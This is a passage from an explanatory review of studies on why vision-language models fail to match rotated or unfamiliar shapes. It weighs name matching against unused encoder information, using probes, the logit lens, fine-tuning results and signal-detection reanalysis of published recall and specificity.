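The third used faces of celebrities, as the known people, and computer-generated faces, as the unknown ones. All were East Asian men, so a model could not tell them apart by sex or ethnicity. An image generator made four new pictures of each person, with different poses, lighting and clothes. Shahgir and colleagues then asked each model to name the celebrities and kept only those it could identify in at least one picture.

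They added a fourth test, in which the model had to pick the painting by the same artist as a reference painting. They again divided the paintings by whether the model could name the artist.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, both when it answered directly and when the prompt told it to think step by step.

| Material | Nameable, direct | Not nameable, direct | Nameable, step by step | Not nameable, step by step |
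|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object parts | 53.8% | 40.3% | 65.3% | 47.9% |
| Drawn shapes | 99.7% | 57.1% | 99.9% | 37.7% |
| Faces | 83.9% | 65.7% | 85.2% | 63.8% |
| Paintings | 72.0% | 47.8% | 73.0% | 37.2% |

Nameable items were easier in every row. The other models mostly followed the same pattern, although the weakest scored too close to chance for a clear difference to appear. Gemma-3-4B scored about 25% on both kinds of object part, which is no better than guessing.

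Some of the difference between nameable and unnameable items in the second row could come from the shapes themselves, because a star and a circle look less alike than two tangled squiggles do. Shahgir and colleagues made another measurement that helps check this. They compared the numbers inside the language decoder for the REF item with those for each of the four options, and counted the most similar option as the answer. The model doesn't have to produce any words, so this method gives a rough idea of how hard the items are to tell apart visually.

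For Qwen3-VL-8B, this internal comparison scored 100% on common shapes and 86% on squiggles, a gap of 14 points. The gap in the model's direct answers was 43 points, so differences in how hard the shapes are to see would account for only about a third of it. For object parts, the internal gap was 7 points and the direct-answer gap was 13.5.

The face results look different on this measure. The internal comparison scored 93% on celebrities and 74% on unknown people, a gap of 19 points, and the gap in direct answers was 18 points. Qwen3-VL-8B seems to represent famous faces more distinctly than unknown ones, so names explain almost none of the gap in its answers. The shape experiment is therefore much better evidence for name matching than the face experiment, at least for this model.

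### When step-by-step reasoning hurts

Writing out its reasoning gives a model more chance to use words. If the model depends on names, this should help with things it can name and do little for things it can't. Qwen3-VL-2B's results fit this prediction well. When it reasoned step by step, its score rose from 54% to 97% on common shapes but went from 29% to 27% on squiggles.

The larger Qwen3-VL models did worse on the squiggles when they reasoned. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 57.1% to 37.7%, and Qwen3-VL-4B from 48.4% to 40.0%. Both could evidently match a fair number of squiggles without words, and lost some of that ability once they started to describe them.

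Written answers in the paper show how this can happen. Qwen3-VL-2B called a point on an aeroplane the nose cone, said that only option C was also on a nose cone, and answered correctly. For a point on a car, it placed both B and D at the top of the rear window, although B was at the bottom, and then picked B without giving a reason. When it had to match a squiggle, it described the reference as a tangled mass with a "roof-like" top, said that option B had the same roof, and got the answer wrong.

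Reasoning did little harm outside Qwen3-VL, changing the squiggle scores of the Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 models by less than 3 points in either direction. Their direct scores were already close to chance, between 26% and 40%, so most had little room to fall. Reasoning also lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's score on celebrities from 77% to 59%, which runs against the theory because the model could name these people.

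### Reading words from inside the decoder

Correct answers on nameable shapes don't prove that a model used the names, so Shahgir and colleagues looked for the names inside the language decoder. They used the logit lens, a technique that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020.

A decoder consists of a stack of layers, and each one updates the list of numbers for every token. After the last layer, a matrix $W$ converts a token's list into a score for every word (or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. The logit lens applies this last step early. If $h_\ell$ is the list for an image token after layer $\ell$, then

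$$s_\ell = W h_\ell$$

gives the scores that the vocabulary would receive if the decoder stopped at that layer. The highest-scoring word is a rough indication of what the numbers represent at that point.

For a token from a drawing of a star, Gemma-3-12B's first thirty or so layers gave unrelated words such as "and" and "from". In the next few layers, "triangle", "reddish" and "pointed" appeared. The top word became "star" at about layer 34 and later "five", presumably for the star's five points. A token from a photograph of the singer Jungkook led to his name and then to "BTS", his band. A token from a squiggle led to "legs".

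To go beyond single examples, Shahgir and colleagues collected the top words for all the image tokens of each shape, then measured how little the sets for two shapes overlapped. For sets $A$ and $B$, this is the Jaccard distance:

$$D(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one shape gives the words "star", "pointed" and "red", and another gives "circle", "round" and "red", they share one of five distinct words, so the distance is 0.8. The larger the distance, the easier it would be to tell the decoder's numbers apart by the words attached to them. In both Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, common shapes and famous faces had larger average distances than squiggles and unknown faces.

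So the names are present in the decoder before it answers, as the theory requires. The logit lens can't show whether the decoder uses them to choose an option, because it only reads the numbers without changing them. The distances could also be larger because a star and a circle look less alike than two squiggles do. Teaching a model a name for a squiggle and then testing it again on the same squiggle is more informative. Shahgir and colleagues found that teaching Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-3-4B invented names for squiggles made both better at matching them.

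### Poor recognition of overall shape

Shahgir and colleagues connect their results to earlier work on VLMs' reliance on language. They cite Vo and colleagues' *Vision language models are biased* for the finding that VLMs inherit biases from the language model they are built on.

Separate research has examined how well networks recognise shape at all. In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a study in *iScience* comparing people with more than 200 deep neural networks of many designs. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, and others kept only a texture, such as fur, with no outline. In a third kind, many small objects filled the frame, which preserved the inner details but destroyed the usual outline.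 No network matched the human pattern across all the conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when the overall silhouette was the only cue. Spektrum's *Menschen erkennen undeutliche Bilder besser als KI-Modelle* mentions AI mistaking a manipulated picture for a crossword puzzle.

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional networks with silhouettes, outlines and glass figurines. The networks classified some silhouettes correctly but could not classify the outlines or figurines. Baker and colleagues suggested that the networks picked up local pieces of shape, such as a curve or a corner, but missed how the pieces fit together. Researchers still disagree about how general this is. In the position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) calls the literature on shape and texture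 "split and unresolved" and argues that the design of convolutional networks causes their preference for texture. That argument does not directly apply to VLMs, whose encoders are usually transformers.

Poor recognition of overall shape would help to explain why a VLM relies on names. It would also explain the Omniglot results without reference to names. If the encoder captures the curves of a Glagolitic letter but not their arrangement, two such letters will be hard to match whatever the decoder does. The problem would then be in the encoder, and naming would matter little.

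Two results suggest that this is not the main problem for recent VLMs. All six models that Qiu and colleagues tested named at least 94.5% of the PACS sketches, which have little texture. This task was easier than the one in *iScience*, because the models had only seven names to choose from and sketches have inner lines that silhouettes lack. Qwen3-VL-8B's internal numbers were also good enough to match 86% of squiggles, which have no texture.

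### Errors that name matching would not produce

A model that only matched names should accept a rotated copy of a photograph, because both pictures show the same subject. Qwen3-VL-8B named every photograph correctly but accepted only 3 of the 600 rotated copies. Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted 113. Gemini-2.5-Pro did far better but still rejected 88 rotated copies of photographs whose subjects it could name. Name matching would lead to false matches, but almost all the errors on photographs were missed matches.

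A defender of the view could reply that a shared name isn't enough to answer the rotation question. "Can I get the second image?" is about the picture, and two photographs of dogs are usually different pictures. On this weaker version of the view, names help when the question is whether two things are the same, and help less when it is about a rotation. That fits the scaling results, where the question was whether the characters were the same and models did much better on English letters. It also fits the results for GPT-5.2, which matched shrunken English letters far better than shrunken Omniglot characters but did no better on rotated Times New Roman than on rotated Omniglot.

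Qwen3-VL-8B is the clearest example because both research groups tested it. In Shahgir and colleagues' shape task, it scored 43 points higher when the shapes had names. In Qiu and colleagues' scaling test, it did much better on English letters than on Omniglot. In their rotation test, it answered no to nearly every question, including those about photographs and English letters, so the lack of a name was not why it rejected rotated copies. This tendency to answer no could not have affected the result of Shahgir and colleagues' task, which always required a choice among four options.

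### Two different dogs

The most direct test would use pairs of objects that have the same name but different shapes. A researcher could show the model a photograph of one dog and a rotated photograph of another, and ask whether rotating the first would give the second. A model that matches names will answer yes.

It is unclear whether SERGE contains such pairs. Qiu and colleagues describe the second picture in a non-matching pair only as a transformed version of "a different image", without mentioning a rule about its category. The 200 pictures are spread evenly over seven categories, so if Qiu and colleagues drew the second picture at random from the others in the same style, about one non-matching pair in seven would share a category. That would be roughly 83 of the 600 non-matching pairs of photographs. A model that matched category names would accept all of these, so its specificity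 would be about 86%.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro both had a specificity of 100% on photographs. If same-category pairs were present, neither model was just matching category names, and this view fails for the two strongest models in the study. If they were absent, matching names would be enough for a perfect score on photographs, since every matching pair would share a name and no other pair would. GPT-5.2's 99.5% might then say little about its ability to recognise a rotation, and part of the gap between photographs and Omniglot would come from an easier test. (Specificity tells us less about the Qwen models, because three of the four rejected most of the matching pairs as well, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B rejected almost half of them.)

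For English letters, Qiu and colleagues left out non-matching pairs made from the capital and lowercase forms of one letter because they considered these ambiguous. This makes sense for C and c, which have the same shape. But A and a share a name and look nothing alike, as do G and g, and such pairs would have shown whether a model was matching names. Without them, Gemini-2.5-Pro's perfect specificity on rotated Times New Roman letters is as consistent with name matching as with shape comparison.

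Photographs of two dogs would not be an ideal test either, because a model could reject the pair by the dogs' colour or the background without comparing their shapes. Sketches of two giraffes would offer fewer such clues. GPT-5.2 wrongly accepted 2 of the 600 non-matching sketch pairs, and Gemini-2.5-Pro accepted 1. If even a few dozen of those pairs showed two animals of the same kind, both models must have used more than the name.

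## The view that shape is encoded but not used in the answer

Matching squiggles could be identified much more reliably from Qwen3-VL-8B's internal representations than from its answers. Something similar could explain the Omniglot results. The vision encoder may record the shape of a Glagolitic letter well enough, but the model may then fail to use it in its answer.

Qiu and colleagues take this view of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, saying that its encoder "appears to retain the invariance" but that the signal disappears when the encoder works with a language decoder. The view is compatible with name matching, since a model that relies on names would leave shape information unused. It also implies that the loss occurs after the encoder, which researchers can test by reading the encoder's output directly.

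### Similarity between a character and its rotated copy

Qiu and colleagues first condensed the encoder's output for each picture into a single list of numbers, or vector. They then compared the vectors for a character and its rotated copy using cosine similarity. For vectors $a$ and $b$, this is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

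They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder and three that other developers build into VLMs: CLIP and SigLIP, trained on captioned images, and DINOv2, trained on images alone. Similarity was high for rotations of up to about 30 degrees and fell at larger angles. It fell most steeply for DINOv2 and stayed relatively high for SigLIP and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder.

High similarity between rotated copies means little unless different characters are less similar. All Omniglot pictures show black strokes on a white page, so their vectors probably have a lot in common. Suppose the vectors for two unrelated characters share a part of length 3, and each also has its own part of length 1, with all three parts at right angles. Then $a \cdot b = 9$ and each vector has length $\sqrt{10}$, so their similarity is 0.9, even though the characters have only the ink and the page in common. An encoder that gave every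 character the same vector would score 1 on rotated copies but could not tell characters apart.

Qiu and colleagues report similarities only between characters and their rotated copies, not between different characters, so the result can't show that the encoder's output is good enough to recognise a match.

### Reading the angle with a linear probe

Their next test was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the output of an unchanged encoder. It checks whether that output holds a particular piece of information in an accessible form. The classifier can compute little by itself, so a high score means that the information was already in the output.

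The probe had to say by how much a character had turned, choosing from nine angles between 10 and 90 degrees. It received the vector $a$ for the original and the vector $b$ for the rotated copy, and gave each angle $k$ a score

$$s_k = u_k \cdot a + v_k \cdot b + c_k$$

where $u_k$, $v_k$ and $c_k$ are learned weights. The angle with the highest score was its answer. Qiu and colleagues report accuracy on scripts that the probe had not seen in training:

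| Encoder | 10 degrees | 50 degrees | 90 degrees | All nine angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 86.5% | 64.0% | 100.0% | 78.3% |
| CLIP | 91.3% | 68.1% | 99.1% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder | 94.3% | 64.1% | 99.8% | 83.3% |
| DINOv2 | 98.0% | 82.4% | 99.7% | 93.3% |

Guessing would score 11.1%. A probe with thousands of inputs can fit accidental patterns in its training data, so *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compares its probes with others trained on shuffled answers, repeating the shuffled training 1,000 times. Accidental patterns are unlikely to explain the scores here because they would not carry over to new scripts.

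The near-perfect scores at 90 degrees may be partly due to the way computers rotate pictures. A quarter turn moves every pixel intact, while other angles require blending neighbouring pixels, which changes the edges slightly. The scores at those other angles are harder to explain this way, and the encoders do seem to record how far a character has turned.

That is evidence for equivariance, whereas high cosine similarity would be evidence for invariance. If an encoder were perfectly invariant, $b$ would be the same at every angle and the probe could only guess the angle. DINOv2 had the steepest fall in similarity and also the best angle accuracy, which is expected if its numbers change more when a picture turns. The two results support different properties, although Qiu and colleagues treat them as consistent with each other.

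Reading the angle is also a different task from deciding whether two pictures match. The probe was given only matching pairs, so it was never tested on telling them from non-matching ones. It might even have read the angle mostly from the second picture, since the originals were all upright and many scripts have vertical or horizontal strokes whose tilt is easy to detect.

In fact, a probe of this form could not learn to recognise matches in general. Take two characters $A$ and $B$ with rotated copies $A'$ and $B'$, and let $S$ be the probe's score for "yes". It would need high scores for $(A,A')$ and $(B,B')$ and low scores for $(A,B')$ and $(B,A')$. But because the score only adds a contribution from each picture,

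$$S(A,A') + S(B,B') = S(A,B') + S(B,A')$$

Both sides contain the same terms, so however good the encoder is, the two matching pairs can't both score above a threshold while the other two score below it. A language decoder has no such restriction, but we can infer little from the probe's 83% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder about whether the decoder had the information it needed to recognise a match.

### A test that compares the two pictures

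In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that does compare the two pictures. A small network converted each picture's vector into a list of 128 numbers. The classifier then took the absolute difference between the two lists and used it to decide whether the second picture was a rotated copy or a mirror image. Using the difference avoids the problem with adding separate scores.

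The material included block figures like Shepard and Metzler's, tabletop scenes with fruit, and strings of three to six characters. The strings were English words, random letters, or invented symbols from the PseudoSloan font. These symbols are a reasonable stand-in for an unfamiliar script. Telling a rotated string from a mirrored one is probably harder than telling apart the different characters in SERGE. There were 20,000 pairs of each type.

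Mason and colleagues tested CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and a ViT trained to classify labelled photographs, each in three sizes. The earlier layers of every model held enough information to do the text tasks, but only CLIP and DINOv3 kept it through to their final layers. With freely rotated block figures, only the largest DINOv3 model succeeded, and only around layer 18.

For some encoders, then, part of the loss happens before the language decoder receives anything. A decoder that is given only the final layer can't recover what a middle layer held. (A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, though. Mason and colleagues averaged the numbers over all patches, which can hide details that a decoder with access to each patch could use.)

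The CLIP result supports the view that the encoder's output retains shape information, even for invented symbols. However, the classifier learned from thousands of pairs like those in the test, so the result shows only that a system trained for this comparison can find the information. A VLM's decoder may never have had such training.

### Idefics2 and its encoder

To examine the decoder's role, Qiu and colleagues tested Idefics2, an open VLM from 2024 with 8 billion parameters. They describe its SigLIP encoder as frozen, meaning that the developers left it unchanged, so any failure should come from a later stage. The model averaged 53.6% accuracy in the rotation test on six Omniglot scripts, which is close to chance.

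Idefics2 usually answered yes. It accepted 99% of the rotated Tengwar characters and all of the non-matching pairs. Braille was the exception, with 47% recall, 86% specificity and the highest accuracy of the six, at 66%. Idefics2 also did badly on familiar letters, with 58% accuracy on Times New Roman and 55% on handwritten English.

But the encoder inside Idefics2 is a modified version of the one that Qiu and colleagues probed. In *What matters when building vision-language models?*, Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues (2024) describe how they started from SigLIP and trained the whole model, including the encoder, partly to make SigLIP work with larger pictures in their original proportions. They adjusted some parts with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights and learns a small correction to them.

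Idefics2 also has a step between encoder and decoder that condenses each picture from 729 tokens to 64. Laurençon and colleagues found that this step improved scores on ordinary questions about photographs and text, but it could still discard the position of a small stroke, which those questions seldom depend on. The Idefics2 result could reflect a failure in the decoder, but it could also come from the changed encoder or the condensing step.

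### Encoders compared with the models built on them

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Hidden in plain sight* (a separate work from Hemmat and colleagues' paper on shape recognition, which has the same main title). They used VLMs whose encoders really were frozen, so the encoder they tested alone was identical to the one inside the model.

In most of Fu and colleagues' tasks, the model was given a reference picture and had to choose among several options. To test the encoder, they chose the option whose encoder output was most similar to that of the reference. This test has the baseline that the cosine measurements on Omniglot lacked, because the right option has to be more similar to the reference than the wrong ones are. For depth, they instead trained an extra component to read the encoder's output, and for the odd-one-out task, they picked the picture least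 similar to the others.

The table shows results for two of their four encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP.

| Task | Chance | DINOv2 alone | VLM with DINOv2 | SigLIP alone | VLM with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point after a change of viewpoint or light | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 63.2% | 24.6% |
| Matching parts of two objects | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 39.1% | 30.4% |
| Parts with the same function | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 24.8% | 14.7% |
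| Which of two objects is closer | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 84.0% | 66.3% |
| Same art style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 74.4% | 42.7% |
| Odd one out among three or four objects | 25–33% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 58.7% | 32.0% |

The VLM did worse than its encoder in every row. The task in the first row is the closest to recognising a rotated picture, and the gap for DINOv2 there was 65 points. SigLIP scored at chance on parts with the same function even without a decoder, so in that case this method found little information that the VLM could have lost.

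Fu and colleagues also replaced the pictures with blank ones, and the models' answers followed much the same pattern. The VLM with SigLIP judged depth correctly 66.3% of the time with the original pictures and 61.2% with blank ones, so much of its apparent skill came from regularities in the questions.

They then looked for where the information disappeared. The same kind of comparison still worked on the image representations in the connecting layer and through most of the language decoder. Adding learned prompts to the question helped only slightly. When they trained one component at a time, training the language decoder gave the highest accuracy on most tasks.

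In the main test models, the language decoder was also frozen and only the connecting layer was trained. A decoder that was never trained on images may be unusually bad at using them. Three more widely used models, Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, had encoders trained for use in a VLM, and they also did worse than their own encoders. All of these models are old by current standards, and none of the six tasks used rotated sketches or unfamiliar scripts.

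Experiments on simple drawings and surfaces give similar results:

- *Vision language models are blind* (2024) examined the encoders of two small models, LLaVA-OneVision and Phi-3.5. Linear probes could answer questions about pairs of circles and count where two lines cross with at least 99.47% accuracy.
- *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested how well four VLMs, including Qwen2.5-VL-3B, judge the slant of a textured surface. Probes on the encoders accounted for over 99% of the variation in slant, although the models' own answers were poor.
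- Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, improved the accuracy of LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without further training, by masking the picture to emphasise regions that the models' deeper layers already attended to.

Other results attribute more of the errors to the encoder. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) probed VLMs at several stages. It traced errors in counting and in recognising fine-grained categories mainly to the decoder, but also found that encoders capture the arrangement of things in a picture poorly. Readers need that arrangement to distinguish two unfamiliar characters made of similar strokes. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) found that a better language model raised scores about equally on all kinds of benchmark, while a better encoder helped most with fine-grained classification.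 Whether the encoder or the decoder limits a VLM evidently depends on the task, and probes of depth or slant are only indirect evidence about rotated characters.

For unfamiliar shapes that have not been rotated, there is direct evidence from two models that shape information reaches the language decoder but isn't used in the answer. Shahgir and colleagues compared squiggles using the numbers inside the decoder. This comparison identified the right squiggle 92% of the time for Gemma-3-4B and 87% for InternVL3.5-8B, while the models' direct answers were right 31% and 28% of the time. The internal scores are for whichever decoder layer worked best, which inflates them a little, but by much less than the gap of about 60 points.

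### Training a model to describe sketches

If the decoder has the information but does not use it, training the decoder alone should help. Qiu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B by freezing the encoder and training only the decoder with LoRA. They used 3,729 PACS sketches that were not in their test set and trained the model to describe each one with answers such as "The image shows a sketch of a dog." The training included no pairs and no questions about rotation or size.

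They then tested the model on the 200 sketches in SERGE:

| | Recall before | Recall after | Specificity before | Specificity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated sketches | 12.72% | 81.50% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Shrunken sketches | 86.62% | 93.75% | 99.25% | 99.38% |

Accuracy on rotated sketches rose from 56% to 91%, close to GPT-5.2's 92% in the main test. Recall rose by 69 points. The starting recall differs by a few points from the 4.5% and 6.7% that the same model scored in two other tests on rotated sketches, but this difference is small compared with the gain.

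The encoder did not change, so its output must already have contained the information the trained model used to tell the matching pairs from the others. This is the strongest evidence from Qiu and colleagues that useful information was going unused.

It is less clear what the training changed. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the decoder has trouble reaching the geometric information without "semantic grounding", meaning a link to words and concepts. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B could already name nearly all the sketches, so better naming alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain.

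Training on thousands of descriptions may have made the model more inclined to use the names it already knew. It might then answer the rotation question by checking whether both pictures show a dog, for example. It could score well this way without comparing shapes if the non-matching pairs never showed two objects of the same kind, but it is unclear whether any did.

Alternatively, the model may have become less inclined to answer no. Before training it rejected nearly everything, and it may already have had internal information that distinguished the pairs but was not reflected in its answers. Training on descriptions of photographs would help to separate these explanations, as would testing the sketch-trained model on Omniglot, whose characters it has few names for.

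### Teaching names and teaching comparison

Shahgir and colleagues used training to separate the effect of learning names from the effect of practising comparison. In one experiment, they taught Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-3-4B a name for each of ten squiggles. Some versions learned ordinary nouns such as "brick" and "anchor", others people's names such as "John", and others random strings such as "0QK2Z2". Each training question showed one picture with at most two shapes, so the models did not practise comparing shapes across pictures.

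The researchers then gave the models the original matching task again:

| Model | Before training | Random strings | People's names | Ordinary nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 29.0% | 62.8% | 70.2% | 86.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.5% | 65.1% | 41.0% | 50.5% |

Even meaningless names helped both models considerably. Qwen3-VL-2B's written reasoning shows it using the names it learned. For example, after learning ordinary nouns, it identified the reference squiggle as a stack of bricks and picked the option with the same name.

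After the training, the comparison based on internal numbers also became more accurate, so learning the names had made the squiggles easier to tell apart inside the model. The gain therefore came only partly from better use of existing information. This may be why Qwen3-VL-2B scored 86.0% with ordinary nouns, higher than the 74.2% that comparing its internal numbers had given before the training.

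In a second experiment, Shahgir and colleagues trained the same two models directly on matching, using 1,000 pairs of pictures containing squiggles. They then tested the models on new squiggles and on mazes, which are made of straight walls on a grid and look nothing like squiggles. The maze sizes in the table are the dimensions of the grid.

| Test material | Qwen3-VL-2B before | Qwen3-VL-2B after | Gemma-3-4B before | Gemma-3-4B after |
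|---|---|---|---|---|
| New squiggles, same complexity | 28.8% | 98.7% | 31.9% | 98.7% |
| Most complex squiggles | 28.7% | 61.4% | 27.0% | 63.2% |
| Mazes, size 4 | 34.2% | 99.4% | 37.3% | 99.1% |
| Mazes, size 10 | 24.0% | 62.8% | 28.0% | 81.1% |

The models had no names for the mazes, so they must have learned something more general than a set of labels. The logit lens results are consistent with this. Qwen3-VL-2B was more accurate after training on matching than after training on ordinary nouns, even though the words it attached to different squiggles were less distinct.

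Part of the improvement could come from practice with the format, which gave one reference and four lettered options. The models also improved on faces and object parts, which were tested in the same format. Qwen3-VL-2B's score rose from 41.1% to 60.4% on unknown faces, but only from 32.4% to 38.1% on object parts without names. To test a different format, Shahgir and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-2B to describe in its own words what had changed between two computer-drawn scenes. Another language model graded the descriptions from 0 to 10, and the average rose from 4.5 to 5.1. Some of the skill therefore carried over to the new format, though the gain was much smaller than on the mazes.

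### Learned shortcut or fundamental limitation

Shahgir and colleagues conclude that many failures of current VLMs reflect "a learned shortcut rather than a fundamental limitation". In their view, the models rely on names because of the usual training. If 1,000 examples are enough to teach a small model to compare shapes, its design doesn't prevent it from doing so.

Qiu and colleagues call the limitation fundamental because the failures occurred in models of different families and sizes and with different prompts. They note that Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy on rotated characters hardly changed across three wordings of the question.

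The two groups use the word differently. A weakness that persists in larger models and under new prompts may still go away with different training, because neither a larger size nor a new prompt changes what the training rewarded. In Qiu and colleagues' own sketch experiment, for example, training the decoder alone removed most of the errors on rotated sketches. For the small open models, "learned shortcut" fits the evidence better, at least for sketches and for unrotated shapes.

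Rotated characters from unfamiliar scripts are a harder case. Shahgir and colleagues do not describe rotating the shapes in their matching task, and Qiu and colleagues tested the sketch-trained model only on sketches. A decoder that has learned to match two squiggles in the same orientation may fail when one is rotated, because the encoder's output changes with the angle. For Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.2, both descriptions are guesses about the cause, since outside researchers can't read the output of their encoders.

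## How much of the gap comes from the test itself

Name matching and unused shape information are both explanations of the scores, but the scores also depend on how Qiu and colleagues designed the test. They put yes-or-no questions to models that often say no regardless of the image, rotated photographs and characters by different angles, and used two sets that contain only 52 letters. Some of these choices change the size of the gap for particular models, but several made it look smaller than it is.

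### Separating answer bias from sensitivity

Signal detection theory separates how well an observer tells two cases apart from how readily the observer says yes. Suppose that a model computes some amount of evidence for a match from each pair of pictures. The amount varies from pair to pair but is higher on average for matching pairs, and the model says yes when it passes a threshold, called the criterion. If the evidence follows a normal curve of the same width for both kinds of pair, the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity:

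$$d' = z(\text{recall}) + z(\text{specificity})$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A model with 16% recall and 84% specificity has a d′ of 0. It usually answers no, but it can't distinguish pairs where the correct answer is yes from pairs where it is no.

A perfect score makes d′ infinite, because $z(100\%)$ is infinite. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses d′ to score VLMs that judge whether two photographs show the same animal. It applies the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of yes answers and 1 to the number of pairs. A model that wrongly says yes to none of 468 pairs is then scored as saying yes to 0.5 of 469, or about 0.1%.

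Qiu and colleagues do not calculate d′. All the d′ values below are new calculations from their published recall and specificity, with the log-linear correction. These are the values for their main rotation test:

| Model | Photographs | PACS sketches | Times New Roman | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

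All three models were most sensitive on photographs and least sensitive on Omniglot, so answer bias did not create the gap, though it changed its size for two of them. With no bias towards yes or no, a model's accuracy would equal the share of the normal curve below d′/2. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, that would be 98% on photographs and 88% on Omniglot, a gap of 10 points instead of the reported 16. GPT-5.2's gap would stay at 24 points. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's would grow from 24 points to 35, because its bias towards no lowered its accuracy far more on photographs than on Omniglot, where its sensitivity was already low.

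The d′ values for photographs are rough estimates. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when one of the two rates is at its ceiling, differences in d′ reflect only the other rate. All three models had 100% specificity on photographs, possibly because the non-matching pairs were too easy. With no false yeses in 600 pairs, the actual false-yes rate could still be as high as 0.5%, which would lower each photograph value by about 0.6 but leave it far above the Omniglot values.

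### What the calculation assumes

GPT-5.2's results on printed letters and Omniglot show why the correction matters, and also how far to trust it. Its accuracy was slightly higher on Omniglot (75.6% against 74.3%), which seems to count against any advantage for familiar characters. But its sensitivity was lower:

- Times New Roman: $z(53.4\%) + z(95.1\%) \approx 0.09 + 1.64 = 1.73$
- Omniglot: $z(70.2\%) + z(80.9\%) \approx 0.53 + 0.87 = 1.40$

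GPT-5.2 answered yes more readily for unfamiliar characters. This brought its answers closer to an even split between yes and no, and raised its accuracy enough to hide the lower sensitivity.

This comparison depends on the two normal curves having the same width. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) reanalysed 11 datasets from people detecting faint patterns or letters and found that evidence usually varied more when the target was present. In that situation, d′ overstates the sensitivity of cautious observers and understates that of lenient ones. The widths can also differ for language models. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three text-only models on factual questions, and in all of them the evidence for correct answers was more variable, by a factor of roughly 1.2 to 1.9.

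One recall value and one specificity value aren't enough to work out the two widths. If the evidence from matching pairs varied about 1.7 times as much as the evidence from non-matching pairs, GPT-5.2 would be equally sensitive to printed letters and Omniglot characters. That ratio is within Cacioli's range, so the difference between 1.7 and 1.4 is suggestive at best.

For same-or-different questions, the estimated sensitivity also depends on the rule the observer is assumed to follow, such as classifying each item separately or judging the difference between them (*Deciphering human decision rules in motion discrimination*, Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2021). The formula above treats each pair as a single item, as *Testing multi-scale processing in the auditory system* does for pairs of sounds. This simplification is reasonable for comparing one model across conditions, but the values should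 not be compared with d′ from human experiments that used other rules.

### Rewording the rotation question

To check for answer bias, Qiu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Gemini-2.5-Pro two other wordings. The "balanced" one asked, "Are these two images rotated versions of each other?" The forced-choice one made the model pick between option A, a single character shown twice with one copy rotated, and option B, two different characters. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-32B were:

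| Characters | Wording | Recall | Specificity | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | Original | 13.5% | 94.9% | 0.5 |
| Omniglot | Balanced | 14.2% | 96.4% | 0.7 |
| Omniglot | Forced choice | 88.8% | 39.1% | 0.9 |
| Times New Roman | Original | 6.0% | 99.1% | 0.8 |
| Times New Roman | Balanced | 3.4% | 100.0% | 1.3 |
| Times New Roman | Forced choice | 81.0% | 100.0% | 3.9 |

(The original wording gave a d′ of 1.5 on Times New Roman in the main test and 0.8 here. Most of the difference comes from four false yeses among 468 pairs, which shows how unstable d′ is near a perfect score.)

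Qiu and colleagues conclude that under forced choice the model "trades false negatives for false positives", which fairly describes the Omniglot result. The small rise in d′ there might not be real, since it would disappear if the evidence from non-matching pairs were about 1.2 times as variable as the evidence from matching pairs.

On the printed letters, recall rose from 6% to 81% and the model accepted no false matches, so the improvement did not come from accepting more false matches, and it holds under any assumption about the curves. Even if the true false-match rate were 0.6%, the highest rate reasonably consistent with the data, d′ would be about 3.4. The sceptic is right that the original question badly underestimated this model, but a better question also made the advantage of familiar characters much easier to see. Accuracy was 52.6% on printed letters and 52.0% on Omniglot under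 the original wording, compared with 90.5% and 65.3% under forced choice.

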